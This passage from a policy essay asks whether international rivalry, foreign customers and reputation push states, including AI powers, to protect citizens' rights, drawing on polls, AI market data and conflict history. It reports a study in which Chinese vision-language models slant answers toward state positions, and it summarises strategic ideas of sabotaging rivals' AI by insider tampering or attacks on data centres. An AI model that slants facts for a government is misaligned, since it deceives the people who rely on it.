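Beaulieu and colleagues think these studies missed the countries that could not borrow on the bond market. Between 1987 and 2003, democracies had a rating from one of the two main agencies in 67 per cent of country-years, and autocracies in only 17 per cent. The rated autocracies were mostly oil-rich kingdoms, stable governments in large emerging markets such as China, or states that mattered to Western strategy. A great power with large revenues from AI would probably belong in this group, so lenders might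 not demand much from it.

Lenders also needed the state to protect only some rights. In eighteenth-century Britain, no more than about one person in twenty could vote, yet the government borrowed on better terms than France. Lenders wanted a parliament that would protect their loans, which didn't require giving the vote to the people whose taxes paid the interest.

### From bondholders to users of foreign AI

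A hospital that runs on another country's AI, like a lender, hands over something valuable and relies on a promise. The foreign government might order the provider to copy patients' records or cut off the service during a dispute. Courts and a legislature that can restrain that government make the promise more believable, so countries with limited governments ought to find it easier to sell AI.

However, the hospital has less power than a British bondholder had. Kalyanpur notes on his blog *The Price of Power* that Schultz and Weingast's argument relies on creditors being part of the borrower's political system. Foreign customers cannot vote, and the law may not protect them as it protects citizens. For example, American intelligence agencies can collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry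 under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French approval, though he said it had not happened.

Foreigners have sometimes won legal protection. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans could not effectively challenge American surveillance. To restore the flow of data, President Biden ordered the creation of a special court in 2022 to hear foreigners' complaints about surveillance. A great power thus accepted a limit on its intelligence agencies because foreign customers mattered to its companies. But the court serves only people from countries that the US government approves, and Americans cannot use it. A later president could also revoke the executive order it rests on.

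Companies that invest abroad may even prefer a government with fewer limits on its power. Beaulieu and colleagues point out that investors need to push aside people who stand in the way of a project, and that autocracies can often do this more cheaply. A developer who wants land and power for a data centre may therefore see residents' rights as a cost.

### Ukraine in July 2025

Outside pressure helped reverse a Ukrainian law of July 2025 that put the country's anti-corruption agencies under the prosecutor general, whom the president chooses. Protests began on 22 July, the day parliament passed the law, and were the first against the government since Russia's full-scale invasion. The next day, when perhaps 10,000 to 16,000 people gathered in Kyiv, President Zelensky promised a new bill. Parliament passed it on 31 July by 331 votes to none.

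According to OSW's *Ukraine* (2025), an analysis from a Warsaw research centre, the European Union had also warned that Ukraine could lose payments from a loan scheme backed by frozen Russian assets, and the International Monetary Fund had warned it might withhold $4.8 billion. OSW attributes the quick reversal to fear of the public and to a stronger Western response than the government had expected.

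The protests and the foreign pressure reinforced each other. OSW thinks people protested partly because they feared the original law would delay Ukraine's entry into the EU, and that the protests emboldened Western governments. This makes it hard to say what foreign pressure would have achieved alone. The new law also repaired only part of the damage, because it still let officials appoint some prosecutors without open competition.

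Ukraine needed foreign money to pay pensions and salaries while it spent its own taxes on the war, which gave its donors leverage. Nobody has that kind of leverage over the United States or China. Great powers still need allies for some things. Washington, for example, relies on the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chip-making machines out of China, but neither country has publicly made its help depend on how Washington treats Americans. Allies facing a common enemy have often ignored much worse treatment of citizens. Portugal, for instance, was a dictatorship when it became a founding member of NATO in 1949.

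### What foreign users of AI reward

Chinese AI has spread quickly abroad despite China's record on rights. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Chinese models were the basis of 10 per cent of the new versions that developers built from open models in November 2023 and 70 per cent in February 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models, the Chinese share of open-model use rose from 2.8 per cent to more than 70 per cent in 14 months. By June 2026 Chinese models of all kinds were processing about 18 trillion tokens a week there, compared with 5.5 trillion for American ones. Many large customers buy directly from American companies, so China's share of the whole market is smaller than its share on OpenRouter.

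Scientists have made similar choices. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models accounted for 60.5 per cent of open-model use in research papers that relied on a single family of models.

Chinese chatbots' share of website visits rose from 3 to 13 per cent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*. The gains were largest in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China. RAND estimates that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, though most people use free versions, so the price difference doesn't affect them.

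Companies that buy AI pay attention to price. Laurie Chen reports in *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership* that many firms are adopting Chinese models even though the models favour Beijing's political positions. The chief executive of Siemens, the German engineering company, saw "no disadvantages" in using them to train software for factories, and mentioned their low cost and how easily his engineers could adapt them.

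An open model removes much of the need to trust its maker's government, so foreign buyers who choose a Chinese one may still care about rights. A company can run the model on its own computers without sending any data to China, and Beijing cannot switch it off. Governments have been warier of Chinese services that require people to send their data to the provider. In early 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's chatbot, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices. They were worried about their own citizens' data and national security, not about how China treats its citizens.

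| What a buyer may want | What provides it | Whether the seller's rights record matters |
|---|---|---|
| A low price | Efficient models or subsidies | No |
| Control over the model | Files the buyer can run and change | No |
| Privacy from a foreign government | Courts that limit secret orders, or running the model at home | Only if the courts protect foreigners |
| A supply nobody can cut off | Legal limits on the seller's government, or a second supplier | Partly |
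| A clear conscience | A government that treats its own people well | Yes |

Many governments have responded to these risks by buying "sovereign AI", meaning chips, data centres or models under their own control. In August 2025 Nvidia said it expected more than $20 billion from such sales that financial year. A government that owns its system has less need to trust foreign courts. It still depends on a foreign supplier for the next generation of chips, but that dependence gives it a reason to care more about export rules than about free speech.

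American sellers have tried to use political values to sell AI. In May 2025 OpenAI offered to help other countries build "democratic AI", which it described as AI that protects long-standing democratic principles. Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. That July President Trump ordered a programme to export packages of American chips, models and applications. Sellers must follow export controls, but the order sets no conditions about rights in the United States or the buying country.

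*Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends that Washington counter Chinese influence by supporting open American models, adjusting export controls and encouraging looser licences. This advice is in line with what users seem to reward. If it is right, the United States could win back customers without improving its rights record.

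### What polls show about the two powers

Opinion of the United States has fallen below opinion of China in much of the world. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. In the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58 to 36 per cent, while the median for China rose from 32 to 46 per cent.

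Yet people still rate the United States higher on freedom. Across the 36 countries, a median of 39 per cent thought the American government respected its people's personal freedoms, and 26 per cent thought the Chinese government did. In Canada the two opinions point in opposite directions:

| Canadians who ... | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| have a favourable view of the country | 33% | 44% |
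| think its government respects its people's freedoms | 34% | 13% |

Many Canadians evidently like China better for reasons unrelated to its record on freedom. Michigan Public (2026) attributes the worldwide shift partly to tensions between President Trump and American allies, and notes that Pew conducted the survey while the United States and Israel were starting a war against Iran. In another survey, the Democracy Perception Index, net opinion of the United States fell from +22 to −16 per cent in two years. Al-Monitor (2026) mentions American tariffs and threats to take Greenland as background, but the survey gave no reason for the fall.

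Fear of a neighbour also seems to matter. Only six of the 36 countries in Pew's survey viewed the United States more favourably than China. Four of those six, India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, have security worries about Beijing.

Rights may still have played a part. The share of Swedes who thought the American government respected its people's freedoms fell from 61 per cent in 2021 to 27 per cent in 2026, and the share fell by 25 points or more in several other rich democracies. But people who dislike a government for its tariffs may also come to think worse of how it treats its citizens, so it is unclear which opinion led to the other. Schulman and colleagues, who report these figures, did not ask whether people had changed what they bought or which countries they wanted as allies.

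People may also want different things from their own government than from a foreign one. In Democracy Without Borders' *Survey*, over two thirds of respondents called democracy at home very important, but in most countries they saw its main purpose as improving living standards. A foreign government that offers cheap AI and new power stations may appeal to them for the same reason.

### When reputation can protect people

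A ruler loses foreign support over an abuse only if an audience abroad can see it, cares enough to act, and has an acceptable alternative. All three conditions held to some extent in the 1950s. Reporters covered American segregation, people in newly independent countries identified with its victims, and their governments could turn to the Soviet Union.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the channel might add to h. Suppose allies and foreign customers provide a third of a state's power. If half of them learn of an abuse, 40 per cent of those care enough to leave, and half of these can find an alternative, the state loses a tenth of that support. Its power falls by about 3 per cent, well short of the 11 per cent threshold in the earlier example. Even if everyone learned of the abuse, the loss would be less than 7 per cent. For a country like Ukraine, which depended heavily on a few funders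 who were watching closely, the loss could be far above 11 per cent.

Rivalry between great powers gives allies and customers an alternative, but it may be a poor one. A customer who leaves an American provider over abuses in the United States might end up with a Chinese one. Washington then has little to lose from those abuses as long as its record looks better than Beijing's, and if Beijing's record gets worse, Washington can let its own slip too. A third supplier with a better record, perhaps in Europe, would put more pressure on both, but its models would have to be good enough for customers to accept.

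Reputation depends on what outsiders can observe, which also puts open societies at a disadvantage. Foreigners know a great deal about American abuses because American reporters, courts and activists expose them. A government that jails its reporters can commit worse abuses with less damage to its reputation. It may therefore respond to foreign criticism by hiding the abuse instead of ending it.

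### How AI-made propaganda could hide abuses

AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce and harder to notice. In an experiment published in 2024, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and colleagues at Stanford had Americans read either real foreign propaganda or articles on the same subjects by GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. About 24 per cent of people who read nothing agreed with the articles' claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the real propaganda and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's articles. The experiment measured agreement straight after reading, so the effect may fade.

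People also increasingly learn about the world by asking an AI. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested how models answer questions about politically sensitive images. Two older Chinese models refused to answer about 9 and 11 per cent of the time. A newer one, GLM-4.6V-Flash, refused only 0.1 per cent of the time, less than any of the non-Chinese models. But Chinese models had shifted towards presenting the images in line with the state's views. The Chinese model families in the study had about 174 million downloads, compared with about 19 million for the others, though many of those downloads were probably for factory or office work where politics never comes up. Every model in the test, Chinese or not, usually failed to give the facts that the researchers expected.

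A fluent but slanted answer may hide more than a refusal does. In 2020, BuzzFeed News reporters were looking for detention camps in Xinjiang, where China had imprisoned huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. They noticed that the Chinese map service Baidu showed blank tiles over known camps. They searched other blank areas, compared them with satellite images from other sources, and identified more than 260 fortified compounds. If Baidu had covered the camps with realistic images of empty desert, the reporters would not have had that clue.

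Foreign satellites would still have photographed the buildings, and AI can now search such pictures far faster than a few reporters could. But a government accused of abuse can dismiss real photographs as AI fakes, and foreigners who want to keep buying from it have a reason to believe the denial.

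## How strongly rivalry presses on entrenched rulers

A ruler has reason to protect rights for the sake of national strength only if his own survival depends on that strength. The model of state power above represents this dependence as w. When Gibbon wrote, a king could lose his realm to his neighbours. Few rulers face that danger now, and AI could lower w further or raise it sharply.

### How often states are conquered

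In 1772, four years before Gibbon published his argument, Austria, Prussia and Russia took nearly a third of Poland's territory, and by 1795 they had taken the rest. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal calls this "state death", the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945 a state died every three years on average, although the world had about a third as many states as now. That is a risk of roughly 0.5 per cent a year for each state, so a ruler who expected to reign for thirty years had about a one-in-seven chance of seeing his state die.

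But bad government did not reliably lead to conquest. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were much more likely to die, because each rival feared the other would seize them first. Poland was a buffer state, and it was freer than the three monarchies that destroyed it. Its nobles elected the king. In 1791 its parliament adopted a constitution that confirmed new rights for townspeople, and Russia invaded the following year.

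Since 1945, states have very rarely been eliminated by force. Fazal's exceptions include North Vietnam's takeover of the South in 1975. She credits a US-promoted norm against taking territory by force, along with nuclear weapons and the growth of trade. Smaller land grabs continue. The political scientist Dan Altman has identified 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), and finds that states now tend to seize a small area and then try to avoid a war over it. A ruler can usually stay in power after losing so little territory.

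Secure borders have helped some bad rulers. Fazal, citing work by Boaz Atzili, notes that Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend his borders. Rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda overthrew him in 1997, but the country kept its borders.

The danger may be growing again. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, says the norm against conquest has been crumbling since Russia invaded Ukraine. Rulers can also lose their lives or freedom while their states survive. In January 2026 the United States seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and soon afterwards the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader. Since w concerns the ruler's own survival, it may be higher than the small number of dead states suggests.

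### How North Korea's government survives

North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, drew a lesson about weapons, not rights, from these attacks. He oversaw a test of hypersonic missiles the day after Maduro's capture, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kim Jong Un Tests Hypersonic Missiles After US Seizes Maduro* (2026). In March he told his parliament that the present situation "clearly proves" his country was right to keep its nuclear weapons (CNN's *Kim Jong Un uses Iran war to justify North Korea's decision*).

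North Korea has survived, although the fragmentation thesis implies that it should have collapsed long ago. Its economy is about a sixtieth the size of South Korea's, and a famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people. But it has around 60 nuclear warheads and material for at least 30 more, according to an estimate that Croucher (2026) cites in *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea’s Little Rocket Man*.

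Iran's government survived even though the United States hit roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war and had unusually good intelligence on where Iran's leaders were. In *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, Bennett (2026) expects that American intelligence on North Korea's leaders will never be that good. A 2022 North Korean law also calls for an automatic nuclear launch if an attack endangers the command system.

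North Korea was fairly safe even before it had the bomb. In 1994 the United States planned to strike its nuclear facilities, and South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, pleaded with President Clinton not to, because a war would kill countless people and ruin the economy. Park and Kidron (2026), in *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*, think Seoul's refusal to risk a war best explains why the North succeeded.

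Rivalry between larger powers has even helped Kim. He has sent Russia thousands of troops and large amounts of military equipment for its war in Ukraine, according to NPR's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026). A South Korean think tank attributes much of the North's recent economic growth to this military production and expects the growth to be temporary (Sokolin 2026, *North Korea’s surprising economic success will be short-lived, report suggests*). The government has remained harsh despite the growth, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Report Highlights North Korea’s Deepening Repression* (2026) mentions reports of more public executions.

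In the model, nuclear weapons lower w because a ruler who has enough of them gains little safety from extra national power. The table shows when two kinds of leader would protect rights, using the earlier invented numbers with h set to zero.

| Leader | Labour weight | w = 0.2 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from unchecked control (b = 0.1) | 0.6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gains from unchecked control (b = 0.1) | 0.1 | No | No | No |
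| Would pay a price at home for abuses (b = −0.1) | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would pay a price at home for abuses (b = −0.1) | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | No |

When a country faces little pressure from foreign rivals, domestic politics decides whether its citizens have rights. A dictator can then refuse rights even while his people do nearly all the work, and a democracy can keep them even if they make it somewhat less powerful.

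### What rulers copy from their rivals

Most leaders of great powers want more than to survive. The Soviet Union had around 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and little reason to fear conquest, but Mikhail Gorbachev loosened censorship and allowed competitive elections, partly because the economy was falling behind the West's. So w does not fall to zero just because nobody can invade. But Gorbachev lost power when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Xi Jinping has told Chinese officials to learn from its collapse. A ruler who has seen this happen may value control more, which raises b.

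The best statistical evidence that rivalry makes governments copy each other concerns technology. *Technological Change and the International System*, by Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad (2021), tracks twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, from 1820 to 2008. Its main analysis uses more than 80,000 observations, each measuring the growth in per-person use of one technology in one country in one year.

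Milner and Solstad compare these growth rates with an index of how concentrated world power was, based on countries' populations, armed forces, energy use, and iron and steel production. The index runs from 0, when all states are equally powerful, to 1, when one state has all the power. When it fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the use of a typical technology grew by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26. The relationship was about a fifth stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which do little to help a country resist its enemies.

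Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. This fits the idea that competition makes governments adopt technology, although some earlier third factor could have caused both.

Sweden's railways show how rivalry can put pressure on entrenched rulers. For more than a quarter of a century, parliament rejected proposals to fund them. Then, in 1853, the Crimean War broke out between Russia and an alliance that came to include Britain and France. Sweden soon decided to invest large public sums in railways, which the politician Johan August Gripenstedt compared to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue. The government went ahead even though large landowners feared that industry would weaken their political position.

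Milner and Solstad did not study the spread of laws or rights, which governments may copy less readily than technology. An independent court can rule against the ruler himself, whereas building a railway may require him to overrule landowners. Joseph Stalin wanted modern industry without legal limits on his power. In 1931 he said the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." He built steelworks and tractor factories while the police sent huge numbers of people to labour camps.

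AI might also weaken the pressure on most governments by concentrating world power. Suppose the United States and China each held 30 per cent of it and 193 other countries shared the rest equally. The index would be about 0.42, as high as it has ever been in the study's data. The two leaders could still compete fiercely with each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

### If one country gets far ahead

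A large enough lead in AI could end rivalry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The first country to build such AI might find ways to locate its rivals' nuclear submarines or intercept their missiles. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call such a lead a "strategic monopoly", in which one state can do as it likes with the others.

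The winner would have nobody left to fear or imitate, so its w would be close to zero. Its own citizens would keep their rights only if their leaders valued those rights or could not take them away. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government impossible to overthrow. People in other countries would have even less protection, because they could not vote in the winner's elections.

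The main objection is that such a lead may be impossible to get. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that getting one would require a very sudden leap in military power that also defeated nuclear deterrence. If AI's military benefits came gradually, other countries could keep up or interfere before the lead became decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet its rivalry with the Soviet Union continued.

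The gap between American and Chinese AI is currently a few months, at least among public models. If AI made all research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A lead that large could win a conventional war, but it might not be enough to find every submarine.

### If rivals can sabotage each other's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to stop any country that tries for a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government that saw a rival approaching dominance could have insiders tamper with the rival's models, or hackers disrupt the cooling of its data centres. As a last resort, it could fire missiles at the data centres. Burying them would take years longer and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and would still leave them open to hackers and disloyal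 staff. Since every country can expect sabotage, none should attempt a monopoly.

A standoff like this would lower w much as nuclear weapons do, because a ruler who knew that nobody could race ahead would have less need to get the most out of his own people. But it would block only attempts at dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* still urges countries to compete in drones, chip-making and the ordinary economic use of AI, and does not expect the standoff to last for decades. So rulers would still have some reason to want a productive country, though such a country might need few workers.

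Sabotage could start a war. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country falling behind might gamble on a limited attack, hoping it would not escalate. They cite a war game about a race for advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Governments would also have to guess how close their rivals were, and better software can improve an AI without visibly changing the data center that runs it. A standoff that depended on such guesses could keep w high for years, because each side would always expect an attack.

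### If rulers leave each other's subjects alone

A few powerful rulers might instead agree, perhaps tacitly, not to stir up unrest in each other's countries. Each would turn away the others' exiles, ignore their prisons and expect the same in return. European monarchs did something similar after Napoleon's defeat. In 1849 Tsar Nicholas I sent a large army to help the Austrian emperor crush a revolution in Hungary, so the Hungarian rebels gained little from living next to a rival empire.

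Such agreements should be easier when only a few states matter. Milner and Solstad note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology, although they opposed each other on almost everything else. If only two or three countries could build the best AI, each leader would have only one or two others to persuade.

A possible hint of this came in November 2026, when the United States withheld support from a UN resolution on North Korean human rights for the first time in 21 years, as Jooheon Kim (2026) reports in *US declines to support UN resolution on North Korean human rights*. The United States said it objected to references to the International Criminal Court, an objection it had not raised the year before. President Trump had suggested that Kim Jong Un might come to a summit in China that week, but no public evidence connects the possible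 visit to the decision.

Rulers are tempted to break agreements of this kind, because one who quietly took in his rival's best engineers would gain skills that the rival lost. But both the temptation and the need for an agreement shrink as machines replace people.

Even after full automation, rulers would also be tempted to support rebellion among a rival's unhappy subjects, because it could still weaken him. Germany sent Lenin home to Russia in 1917 for this reason. Rulers who want each other to refrain from backing rebels have to trust each other for a long time, and they have good reasons not to. Nicholas I of Russia helped Austria suppress the Hungarian revolt in 1849, but in 1854, during the Crimean War, Austria threatened to join his enemies unless he withdrew from territory near its border. This distrust leaves citizens some hope of foreign support, although a government that backs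 rebels only to hurt a rival may drop them once the damage is done.

### When rivalry becomes a reason to restrict rights

So far, strong rivalry (a high w) has been good for people whose work the state needs, but it also gives governments a reason for secrecy, surveillance and emergency powers. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would push the US government to build it quickly, in secret and without public input, even though many people want America to win the race so that democracy defeats authoritarianism. The few people controlling a system that could defeat foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in America, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed.

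This argument depends on AI being decisive, which Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument. If AI's power spread gradually among many companies and agencies, nobody would gain that much control. They also think the race is avoidable, because each country would rather hold back if its rival did too. Suppose a country gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone, and 0 if only its rival races. It should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Inspections that both sides trusted could provide that confidence and remove the excuse for secrecy.

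Russia in 2025 shows how a real threat can lead to restrictions that also serve other purposes. On 1 June, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at several air bases, one in Siberia, with drones hidden in trucks and guided over Russian mobile networks. The authorities had already begun switching off mobile internet in some areas, and the shutdowns then spread across the country. The monitoring group Na Svyazi counted more than 2,000 in July alone. In September the government published a list of approved services that would keep working during shutdowns. It included government websites and Max, a state-backed messaging app, but no independent news. The measure against drones also let officials decide what people could read and which apps they could use to talk to each other. As with China's new exit rules, the government took a power over everyone to deal with a danger that involved far fewer people.

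In the model, rivalry can therefore raise c, the share of its power that a state loses by protecting rights, as well as w. An open mobile network harms Russia more when enemy drones can use it. With a labour weight of 0.6 and h at zero, protecting rights strengthens the state only while c is below about 22 per cent. Above that, a ruler has a reason to restrict rights even if his people still do most of the work, and a higher w strengthens that reason.

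In earlier wars, the need for soldiers pushed governments to expand rights, as when France and Britain extended the vote. If machines did the fighting, governments would have less need to offer rights in exchange for military service, but they would still worry about spies and saboteurs, which could lead them to restrict rights.

A ruler can also exaggerate c, and citizens will find it hard to check him because much of the evidence is secret. Judge Lin could reject the Pentagon's case against Anthropic because the government had to show her its reasons.
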